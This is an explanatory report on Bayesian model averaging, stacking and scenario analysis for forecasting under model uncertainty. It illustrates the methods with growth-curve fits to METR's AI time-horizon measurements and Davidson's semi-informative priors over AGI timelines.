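# Model averaging and scenario analysis in forecasting under model uncertainty

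## Forecasting with several models, none of them certain

Model averaging and scenario analysis are two ways to forecast when several models look plausible and nobody knows which is right. A model here means a statistical model, which describes how some quantity arises in enough detail to give probabilities for future observations. Examples are a growth curve with random scatter around it and a simulation of an economy. This report calls programs such as GPT-5 artificial intelligence (AI) systems, although engineers also call them models. Model averaging combines the models' forecasts into a single set of probabilities. Scenario analysis keeps the forecasts separate to show how they change with the assumptions. Economists, epidemiologists and climate scientists have long had to choose between the two methods, and people who forecast AI progress now face the same choice.

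Much of the AI debate relies on a short series of measurements by METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, fits four growth curves to these measurements, the latest of which is for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The curves fit about equally well but give different forecasts. The average forecast date for AI systems to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human a month is September 2028 with an exponential curve, January 2028 with a power law and November 2027 with a quadratic curve. With the fourth curve, which levels off, AI systems almost never reach that point. For tasks that take a human 125 years, the exponential curve gives July 2032 and the quadratic curve gives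 December 2029.

### Parameters, structure and outside conditions

Even a forecaster who knew that growth was exponential would still face parameter uncertainty, because they would not know the exact growth rate. With an exponential curve, the reanalysis estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), so ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold rise, would take 37 to 51 months. The true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats the human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's own analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the humans who tried and failed, however, raised the measured time horizons by 28 to 47%. The slope of the trend therefore seems more certain than its level, but it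 could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger human testers, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) multiply two S-shaped curves, one for AI systems' basic ability and one for the extra ability they gain from training to reason step by step. Their projection and METR's exponential stay close until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential climbs faster and faster, while their projection slows down unless a new breakthrough adds a third S-curve. Ge and her co-authors concede that data alone cannot rule out either alternative.

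Outside conditions also matter, such as how much firms invest and what governments permit. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A curve whose only input is the release date of each AI system has no term for any of these conditions. It extrapolates the combined effect of the money, policy and effort that produced the past data, and fitting it more carefully won't show whether the laboratories will keep to a slowdown.

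Whether uncertainty is about parameters or structure depends partly on how the models are written. A power-law curve contains the exponential as the special case in which its exponent equals one, so a forecaster who fits only the power law treats the choice between the two structures as a matter of estimating the exponent. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, would prefer, where possible, to build one larger model that includes the separate ones. They turn to averaging because the larger model can take too much effort to build.

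A larger model does not help much where data are thin. In the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one parameter sets how quickly successive doublings speed up. Writing for METR, a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper notes that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first "Automated Coder", the project's milestone for the automation of programming, between 2028 and 2050, and that forecasters have little data on it.

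### The 50% time horizon

The quantity on the vertical axis needs some care, because its definition affects what the curves mean. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts that an AI system will succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has no reliable human time and falls back on estimates. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which amounts to

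P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off with length. With β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the system has a two-in-three chance on a one-hour task and a one-in-five chance on an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work unattended, and AI systems usually finish much faster than the humans did. It also doesn't imply that a system has a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

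The measure has too few tasks at the top of its range. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with the suite it used through mid-2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more as the suite saturates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a single statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. In November 2026 METR released an updated plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued on an exponential path, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI systems had designed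 for them were useful.

The answer also depends on which tasks one picks. The METR author estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's own research work, agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. That would place the 50% horizon for this kind of work at around two to four hours or a little less, far below METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes company data of this sort as proof that the METR chart is badly misleading. A milder reading is that an AI system has many horizons, and METR's suite of clean, automatically graded tasks gives one of the longer ones. On either reading, a forecast of METR's number is not enough to predict what AI systems will do at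 work.

The scale itself is a subtler difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found the relation almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Time horizons doubled more easily while AI systems were passing through the flat stretch, so a bend in the curve there may reflect the scale as much as a change in AI capability.

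### Four shapes of growth

At any moment the doubling time equals ln 2 divided by the growth rate of the horizon, so each shape implies its own path of doubling times. In their simplest forms, with t for time and h for the horizon:

| Shape | ln h as a function of time | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | a + bt | constant, at ln 2 / b |
| Superexponential (here quadratic) | a + bt + ct², with c above 0 | keeps shrinking |
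| Power-law | a + bt^g | shrinks if g is above 1, constant if g = 1, lengthens if g is below 1 |
| Saturating | an S-curve up to a ceiling | lengthens without limit near the ceiling |

METR itself chose the exponential. In the first paper on the measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors (2025) reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that the trend may have accelerated in 2024. The reanalysis, which leaves out the oldest systems, found a doubling time of 4.3 months, which suggests that it did. A single exponential has only one doubling time, so anyone fitting the curve has to decide how far back the record should go.

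People who expect superexponential growth have an argument that does not depend on the data. An AI system that matched humans at everything would have no finite horizon, so at some point the doublings must speed up. The forecast depends heavily on how much they speed up. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of that period. Under the quadratic curve, the doubling time also shrinks steadily, but the horizon stays finite on every date.

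The name "power-law" is slightly misleading, because the power law applies to the logarithm of the horizon. If the horizon itself followed a power of time, it would eventually grow more slowly than an exponential. In the reanalysis, the fitted exponent is above one, so this curve is also superexponential, and its forecast dates fall between those of the exponential and the quadratic.

Saturating curves differ a good deal. The reanalysis puts the ceiling on ability, which rises roughly with the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and her co-authors also fit a simpler S-curve to the horizon itself. That is a much stronger claim, because such a curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so the horizon can double only once more after that. They date the inflection to June 2025. GPT-5 appeared two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about four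 and a half hours if the curve passes near that point. Even the low end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above that ceiling, although METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime. The simple S-curve therefore looks doubtful. Their two-part model, which has a later inflection for reasoning, needs a separate test.

### Predictive distributions, scores and mixtures

To compare or combine such curves, a forecaster has to turn each into probabilities. The predictive distribution of a model is the set of probabilities that it gives to future outcomes, once the forecaster has averaged over the parameter values that remain plausible. In symbols, for data y, future data ỹ, model M and parameters θ:

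p(ỹ | y, M) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ, M) p(θ | y, M) dθ

Suppose that in an exponential model, doubling times of four and six months are equally likely, and that the chance of passing some threshold by 2028 is 90% with a four-month doubling time and 30% with a six-month one. The predictive probability of passing the threshold by 2028 is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The log score of a probability forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and higher is better. A forecast of 0.6 for something that came true scores ln 0.6 = −0.51, while a forecast of 0.05 scores −3.00, so the score penalizes confident errors severely. The score is also proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they really hold.

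A mixture, or linear pool, is a weighted average of several predictive distributions. If one model with a weight of 0.7 assigns a probability of 0.6 to crossing the threshold, and another with a weight of 0.3 assigns 0.1, the mixture assigns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Because the logarithm is concave, a mixture's logarithmic score is never worse than the weighted average of its members' scores. If the threshold is crossed, the mixture scores −0.80, compared with an average of −1.05. A mixture can easily score worse than its best member, which scores −0.51 in this example.

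A mixture averages the probabilities that the models assign to each date, not the dates themselves. An equal mixture of a model centred on 2028 and one centred on 2036 has two peaks. Its mean is 2032, a year to which both models may give very little probability. A forecaster who publishes only that mean leaves out the most useful information from the two models, which is that the probability is concentrated around 2028 and 2036.

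### Whether the true process is on the list

How to choose the weights depends on how the list of models relates to the truth. The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith (1994) distinguished three cases, which Yao and colleagues restate.

- **M-closed:** the process that generates the data is one of the models on the list, though nobody knows which. Someone draws a coin from a bag of three coins with known biases and starts tossing it.
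- **M-complete:** the forecaster has a fuller model that she believes, outside the list, but uses the listed ones because they are easier to compute or to explain. A climatologist with a large simulation might work with a few simple regressions for this reason.
- **M-open:** the true process is outside the list and the forecaster cannot write it down, for want of time, knowledge or computing power.

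Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, use a stricter definition of M-open that includes only problems for which no true model can be conceived, so no problem is both M-open and M-complete.

A forecaster of AI capability is in the M-open case. The horizon of next year's best AI system will depend on research ideas, training runs, budgets and political decisions, and nobody believes that a curve with two to four parameters fully describes that process. The list of candidate models also keeps growing, and there is no reason to think it is complete. In a comment on the reanalysis, Korenblit added a line that bends in early 2024 and is more than seven times as steep afterwards, and found that it fitted about as well as the straight line. Ge and her co-authors proposed a product of S-curves.

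The AI forecaster would find it hard to justify claiming the M-complete case instead. Someone who believed a detailed simulation, such as the AI Futures model, could treat the simple curves as convenient summaries of it, but one parameter in that simulation can move the answer by 22 years, and there is hardly any data to set it. Le and Clarke's stricter reading is more debatable here. Some process will no doubt produce METR's future measurements, but much of it consists of decisions that people have yet to make, and forecasters can reasonably disagree about whether it has a law that anyone could conceive of.

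### Three views on the weights

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, which is the probability that the model is true given the data and assuming that one of the candidates is true. Its defenders see it as simply applying the rules of probability to models as well as to parameters. Other forecasters care only about how well the combination predicts. Some of them choose the weights that would have predicted best on data held back from the fitting, a method called stacking. Others weight every model equally because they distrust weights estimated from a short record. Planners who work under deep uncertainty, where experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities, often assign no weights. They compare the scenarios side by side and look for the assumptions that would change the decision.

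## Weighting models by their posterior probability

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) handles uncertainty about the model as it handles uncertainty about the model's parameters, by averaging over it. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, credits an early description to a 1978 book by the economist Edward Leamer and presents the method as a direct consequence of Bayes' theorem. On this view, if someone accepts the rules of probability and assigns probabilities to models, those rules determine how to combine the models.

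### What a single model leaves out

The usual alternative to weighting models is to pick the one that best fits the data and then calculate as if it were known to be right. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995), David Draper objects that the search shows the analyst was unsure of the structure, yet the final error bars include only the uncertainty about the parameters. They are therefore usually too narrow.

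He cites a simulation by Adams, who tried 114 strategies for building a regression on data in which the outcome was unrelated to any of the predictors. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as good, should have averaged 0.5. It averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that used either of two standard methods to select predictors. The most opportunistic strategy averaged well below 0.001, and some of the worst strategies closely resembled textbook advice.

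The uncertainty omitted by choosing a single model can be large. Suppose that each model in the equal mixture centred on 2028 and 2036 has a standard deviation of one year. The variance of the mixture is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means, or 1 + 16 = 17. Its standard deviation is therefore 4.1 years, whereas a forecaster who picks either model would report one year. Steel gives a real example from research on capital punishment, where different assumptions about what drives homicide produced estimates ranging from 63.6 lives lost per execution to 20.9 lives saved.

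Steel allows that selecting a single model may suit someone who wants to know which model is true and is sure that the list contains it. Most questions are instead about quantities such as next year's inflation or the date when AI systems pass some threshold. These quantities exist whichever model is right, so there is no reason to make the answer conditional on one of them. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987), in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, wanted to carry model uncertainty through to the final decision so that decision-makers could judge how much to hedge.

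### The three formulas

With observed data y, future data ỹ and candidate models M₁ to M_K, the BMA forecast is the mixture

p(ỹ | y) = Σₖ p(ỹ | y, Mₖ) p(Mₖ | y)

The first factor in each term is the predictive distribution of model k. The second is its posterior model probability:

p(Mₖ | y) = p(y | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the prior probability of the model, before the forecaster sees the data, and p(y | Mₖ) is its marginal likelihood. This is the probability that the model gave to the observed data, averaged over its prior for the parameters θₖ:

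p(y | Mₖ) = ∫ p(y | θₖ, Mₖ) p(θₖ | Mₖ) dθₖ

A forecaster therefore has to supply a prior over the models and a prior over the parameters within each model, and the data determine the rest.

Most users give the models equal priors. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan, 2024) notes that standard software does this by default, on the assumption that the true model is on the list. Equal priors are less neutral than they look, because the probability they give an outcome depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Two of the four growth curves fitted to METR's time horizons are superexponential, so equal priors over the four give superexponential growth a prior probability of one half. Equal priors over exponential, superexponential and saturating growth would give it one third.

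The forecaster also cannot avoid the problem by listing every conceivable model. In Draper's example, a sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes has 1,024 possible results. A model of the sequence is any set of 1,024 probabilities that add up to one, so the space of models has 1,023 dimensions, and ten observations can do little to narrow it down. As a compromise, he starts from one sensible structure and adds alternatives where the context or the data suggest them. He points out that good applied researchers already do something similar when they test how much their conclusions would change under other plausible assumptions. Model averaging also assigns a probability to each alternative.

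### Why needless flexibility costs weight

The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the whole prior, so a flexible model's best-fitting parameters count only in proportion to their prior probability. For example, one model of a coin might fix the probability of heads at one half, while another allows any value from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. If ten tosses give five heads, the exact sequence observed has a probability of 1/1,024 under the fair-coin model. The flexible model matches this when its parameter is one half, but most of its prior is on values that fit less well, so its average is only 1/2,772. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, the fair-coin model has a posterior probability of 73%.

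If the ten tosses give nine heads instead, the fair-coin model still assigns the observed sequence a probability of 1/1,024, while the flexible model assigns it 1/110 and ends with a posterior probability of 90%. Flexibility lowers a model's weight only when it is not needed to explain the data. Proponents consider it an advantage that the user does not have to add a separate penalty for complexity.

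The marginal likelihood is also a record of forecasts. By the chain rule of probability, its logarithm equals the sum of the log scores that the model would have earned by predicting each observation from the ones before it:

ln p(y | M) = ln p(y₁ | M) + ln p(y₂ | y₁, M) + … + ln p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

A model with a very spread-out prior scores badly on the first few observations, because its early predictions depend mostly on that prior. Later successes add to the total but do not remove the early losses. The same identity also makes it easy to update the weights when a new observation arrives. The forecaster multiplies each model's current weight by the probability the model assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

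The integral is often hard to compute. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, gives a rough substitute that needs only the best fit. For a model with d parameters, n observations and best-fitting parameters θ̂,

ln p(y | M) ≈ ln p(y | θ̂, M) − (d/2) ln n

The BIC is −2 times the right-hand side, so with equal model priors each weight is proportional to exp(−BIC/2). With measurements for 20 AI systems, each extra parameter lowers the right-hand side by ½ ln 20, or about 1.5. A quadratic curve has one more parameter than an exponential, so if it fits no better, its weight is 0.22 times the exponential's. The approximation keeps only the terms that grow with the number of observations, which means it drops the prior density of the parameters, among other terms. The error in the logarithm therefore does not generally shrink as data accumulate, and with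 a short series it can easily change a weight by a factor of two or more.

### An example with three curves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster wants the probability that AI systems will cross some threshold by a set date. The candidate models are an exponential, a quadratic and a saturating curve, with equal prior probabilities. Their log marginal likelihoods are 0, −1 and −3, respectively. The exponential's can be set to 0 because only the differences affect the posterior probabilities.

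| Curve | Marginal likelihood, relative to the exponential | Weight | Probability of crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | e⁰ = 1 | 0.71 | 10% |
| Quadratic | e⁻¹ = 0.37 | 0.26 | 70% |
| Saturating | e⁻³ = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0% |

The relative likelihoods add up to 1.42, and dividing each by this sum gives the weights. The BMA forecast is 0.71 × 10% + 0.26 × 70% + 0.04 × 0%, or about 25%. The exponential is by far the most probable model and would give a forecast of 10% on its own, but nearly three quarters of the BMA forecast comes from the quadratic curve.

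Suppose the forecaster makes the prior for the quadratic's curvature ten times wider, perhaps out of caution. The curve fits the data as well as before and still gives a 70% chance of crossing, but its marginal likelihood falls about tenfold, to 0.037. The weights become 0.92 for the exponential, 0.03 for the quadratic and 0.05 for the saturating curve. The average chance of crossing falls from 25% to about 12%. The quadratic now has less weight than the saturating curve, even though its marginal likelihood was far higher under the original priors.

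### How the width of a prior gets into the forecast

The curvature is c in the quadratic's formula, a + bt + ct², with t in years. Suppose that only values of c between about 0.1 and 0.3 fit the data well. If the forecaster's prior is uniform from 0 to 1, its density is 1 throughout that range. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 10, its density is 0.1, and the integral is about a tenth as large. The posterior distribution of c does not change, because a factor that is the same for every plausible value of c cancels when the forecaster rescales the probabilities to add up to one. However, the wider prior does lower the quadratic's probability relative to that of the exponential, which has no parameter c.

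Yao and colleagues describe the same effect with a normal prior of scale 10 for a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. Raising the scale to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate, because the prior remains practically flat in that interval, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. If a forecaster keeps widening the prior to express no opinion at all, the model's weight approaches zero, however well the model fits.

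More data do not remove this dependence on the width of the prior, as Steel stresses. Making a prior ten times wider lowers the log marginal likelihood by ln 10, or 2.3, whether there are ten observations or a thousand. But more data can separate the models so clearly that a factor of ten in the odds no longer matters to the forecast. The tenfold widening can change which model gets more weight when the log marginal likelihoods are 0 and −1, but it has almost no effect when they are 0 and −30.

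Defenders of BMA reasonably reply that a wide prior is a substantive claim, and that the forecaster should make only claims she believes. Suppose growth starts with a doubling time of 4.3 months, the estimate from the exponential fit. A uniform prior for c from 0 to 10 then implies an even chance that the doubling time will fall below about three weeks within a year. Few people who use such a prior intend to claim this. If the data then show no such acceleration, the model should lose weight. The remedy is an informative prior, which the forecaster builds from what she knows about comparable cases and checks by working out what data it would lead her to expect. Steel recommends priors that are easy to elicit and robust by construction. Priors on parameters that all the curves share matter less, because a common prior mostly cancels, so the forecaster can concentrate on the parameters that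 differ between curves.

But forecasters often know least about these parameters. The AI Futures Project's parameter for the speeding-up of doublings has much the same role as c. An informative prior can rule out a range that runs to 10, but it is less clear how a forecaster could choose between a range that runs to 0.5 and one that runs to 1.

A second remedy is to report the result under several priors. In the three-curve example, a range for c up to 1 gives an average of 25%. A range up to 0.5 roughly doubles the quadratic's marginal likelihood and raises the average to 34%, while a range up to 10 lowers it to 12%. Readers can then see how much the forecast depends on the width of the prior. This loses part of the appeal of averaging, because the forecaster now has three probabilities instead of one and needs either a further prior to combine them or a reason to leave them separate. Using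 the BIC would hide the dependence on the prior, because it gives the same weights whatever the forecaster's prior for c. The BIC in effect makes its own choice of prior, one that carries about as much information as a single observation, though this may be a sensible convention.

### Davidson's forecast of 2021

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is a well-known application of these ideas to AI forecasting. Davidson asks when somebody will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and that AGI has not arrived.

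Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the chance that an event will happen given how often it has happened before. He treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI, with every value of that chance equally likely at the outset. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 the chance of success was 50% in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which Davidson considers absurd for an ambitious research project.

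He therefore generalises the rule. Each of his candidate update rules has four inputs:

- the **first-trial probability**, the chance that the first trial succeeds;
- the number of **virtual successes**, which controls how fast that chance falls as failures accumulate;
- the **start date** from which to count trials;
- the definition of a **trial**, which can be a calendar year, a given percentage increase in the total number of researcher-years, or a given percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI systems.

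If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success and the prior contains v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Davidson puts a prior over the update rules themselves, which he calls a hyperprior, and reweights the rules to account for the absence of AGI. This is BMA with update rules as the models. In one calculation, he gives equal initial weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, with calendar years as trials and one virtual success. The marginal likelihood of a rule with first-trial probability 1/N is the probability it assigned to 64 failures in a row, which is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + 64).

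| First-trial probability | Probability of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

With the initial weights of one third each, the average for 2036 would be 9.5%. With the updated weights it is 5.4%, because 64 years without AGI are strong evidence against optimistic rules. The rule that gave AGI a high chance of arriving early loses most of its weight, while the other two were almost equally compatible with the long wait. When Davidson starts from 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 instead, the update moves the average only from 0.82% to 0.80%, because the same evidence barely distinguishes between pessimistic rules.

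Davidson also includes the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, under which the observed failures were certain. If this hypothesis starts with a weight of 20%, its weight rises to 23% when the alternative rule has a first-trial probability of 1/300, and to 67% when that probability is 1/10. He finds such a large shift towards impossibility implausible and takes it as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. He is adjusting a prior after looking at what it implies, much as advocates of informative priors recommend.

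For his central estimate, Davidson used a first-trial probability of 1/300 for calendar years. He gave initial weights of 30% each to rules based on calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He also put 85% of the weight on a start in 1956 and 15% on a start in 2000. He says he chose these weights by intuition. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic inputs gave 1% by 2036 and optimistic inputs gave 18%, so he reported several priors as well as an average.

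These figures are now dated. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, later compared the forecasts available in 2022 and rated Davidson's the best of the models that work from broad base rates. It listed his probability of AGI by 2050 as 11%, while the forecasts it classed as human judgement ranged from 40% to 63% for either AGI or AI with a comparable transformative effect. Much of the gap is probably because Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do. He meant his number as a starting point for people to update with that evidence.

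Posterior model probabilities reflect only the data that the forecaster puts into the marginal likelihood, so they can mislead when relevant evidence is left out. Davidson calculated in 2021 that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. The arithmetic is right, but the only evidence it uses is that AGI had not arrived in each of those years. METR's time horizons for AI models were doubling every seven months or faster over much of that period, which would have given an observer who followed them good reason to raise the estimate.

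### What the optimality claim says

Proponents also claim that BMA gives the best possible forecasts if one model is drawn from the list according to the prior model probabilities, its parameters are drawn from their prior, and it then generates both the past data and the future. Given the past data, the future then follows exactly the BMA mixture. Since the log score is proper, no other forecast based on the same data can have a higher expected log score. According to Steel, the mean of the mixture also has the smallest expected squared error, and the intervals are calibrated, so that 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time.

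All of these are averages over the imagined draws, so BMA can still do worse than some single model in a particular case. As Yao and colleagues point out, they hold only if the priors are correct, meaning that both the model probabilities and the parameter priors match the process that generates the cases. A forecaster who widens a prior tenfold for no reason loses the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the closed-world assumption that the true process is on the list, which is false for curves of AI capability. If that assumption holds, the weight of the true model normally tends to one as data accumulate, and averaging protects the forecaster in the meantime.

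*Bayesian model averaging*, a 1999 tutorial by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues that did much to popularize the method, reported that Bayesian model averaging (BMA) gave better predictions on new data in its examples. In one example, which sorted patients with a liver disease into risk groups, 81% of the patients BMA placed in the high-risk group died, compared with 75% of those placed there by a standard selection method and 72% of those placed there by the single most probable model. In a comment printed with the tutorial, Draper called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA", noting that each figure had a standard error of five or six percentage points.

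Draper suspected that the gain from averaging depends mainly on the number of observations per predictor. Another of the tutorial's examples predicted body fat from 13 measurements of 251 people. A single model with all the measurements produced 90% intervals that covered only 86% of new cases. When Draper simulated a data set ten times as large with the same structure, coverage rose to 89% without any averaging. By that reasoning, averaging should matter most when there are few observations, as when forecasters fit three-parameter curves to a couple of dozen AI systems, which is also when the weights depend most on the priors.

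## Weighting models by how well they predict, or equally

Forecasters who care only about how well a mixture predicts treat its weights as settings to tune, not as probabilities that the models are true. On this view, even a model known to be wrong can deserve a large weight.

The idea began with point forecasts, which give a single number instead of probabilities. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, using their past errors to set the weights. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. The economist Elliott compares their method to choosing an investment portfolio, because the best weights depend on how large each forecast's errors are and how closely the errors move together.

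Suppose two unbiased forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 2. The best weight on the first is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds, which gives a combined error variance of 0.67. This is lower than the variance of 1 for the better forecast alone, because the errors of the two forecasts partly cancel. The gain shrinks as the correlation between the errors rises, and it disappears at a correlation of 0.71. The best weight on a model therefore depends partly on how much its errors differ from those of the other models.

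### From point forecasts to stacking

David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992, and Leo Breiman developed it in 1996. The forecaster leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest and predicts the missing value. She then chooses the weights that give the combined predictions the smallest squared error. Leaving observations out matters because a flexible model can closely match the data it was fitted to and still predict new data badly.

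Breiman required the weights to be non-negative, and many users also make them sum to one. Le and Clarke show that requiring a sum of one can be too strict for point forecasts. In their example, two unrelated predictors contribute to the outcome, and each of two models includes only one of them. The right forecast is the sum of the two models' forecasts. If the weights must sum to one, each model gets a weight of a half, and the combined forecast is half the size it should be. When the models' probability distributions are mixed instead, the weights do have to sum to one, because the total probability must be one.

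Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, chose weights for whole distributions by maximising the log score of the mixture. This score is a concave function of the weights, so a numerical search won't stop at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. In general, the best pool gives positive weight to several models, even though the posterior probability of one of them tends to one as data accumulate. A model with positive weight in a pool can fall to zero weight when the forecaster removes another model. The published version (2011) includes an example with six models of returns on the S&P 500 share index, in which models that were clearly inferior on their own still had positive weights.

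Yao and colleagues combined this objective with the leave-one-out predictions of stacking. Their weights maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ], with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

Here y₋ᵢ means all the observations except yᵢ. The inner sum is the probability that the mixture gives to the observation left out, and the outer sum averages the log score over all observations. BMA scores each model separately and turns the total scores into weights, whereas stacking scores the mixture. Stacking can therefore give more weight to a model that predicts well where the others predict poorly, even if its own total score is poor.

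Yao and colleagues could have used squared error here too, but it measures only the centre of a distribution. In one of their examples, many sets of weights produced forecasts with the right mean, but some of those forecasts were broad and oddly shaped.

### Two wrong models and 200 observations

Suppose each observation can be A, B or C. One model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.1, and a rival model reverses those probabilities. Both give C the remaining 0.1. In 200 observations, A occurs 101 times, B occurs 99 times and C never occurs.

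Each A multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by eight, and each B divides them by eight. With equal priors, the posterior odds are therefore 8² = 64 to 1, and BMA gives the first model a weight of 0.985. For stacking, leaving out an observation changes nothing in this example because the models have no parameters to fit. The weight w on the first model maximises

101 ln(0.1 + 0.7w) + 99 ln(0.8 − 0.7w)

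and the solution is about 0.51.

If A and B continue to occur equally often, the BMA forecast gives them probabilities of 0.79 and 0.11. Its expected log score is ½ ln 0.79 + ½ ln 0.11, or about −1.22, hardly better than the −1.26 of either model alone. The stacked forecast gives each outcome about 0.45 and has an expected score of −0.80. The posterior weights are also sensitive to small changes in the data. If two of the As had been Bs, the odds would have been 64 to 1 in favour of the second model, while the stacking weight would have moved only from 0.51 to 0.49.

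A defender of BMA can answer that anyone who saw this record would conclude that both models were wrong and add a third. If the list had included a model giving A and B a probability of 0.45 each, BMA would have favoured it over the first model by about 10³⁹ to 1. This answer is fair when the forecaster can see what is missing. Stacking finds nearly the same forecast without the third model, but it can only mix the models on the list. Both models give C a probability of 0.1, so no weights can reach the score of −0.69 that a forecaster would get by giving A and B 0.5 each.

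### Estimating the held-out probabilities

Most models do have parameters, so the forecaster needs to know what each model would have predicted for an observation without having seen it. The direct way is to refit every model once for each observation. Four growth curves and 20 AI systems would require 80 fits, which is manageable, but the cost becomes prohibitive with thousands of observations and slow models. Yao and colleagues use a shortcut that usually needs only one fit per model:

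1. Fit the model to all the data and draw a large number of parameter values θˢ from the posterior distribution.
2. For observation yᵢ, give each draw a ratio of 1/p(yᵢ | θˢ). Draws that made yᵢ likely count for less, which removes the influence of yᵢ on the fit.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard description of long tails, to the largest 20% of the ratios. Replace those ratios with smoothed values and cap them, so that a few extreme draws do not dominate.
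4. Average p(yᵢ | θˢ) over the draws, using the smoothed ratios as weights. The result estimates p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M).
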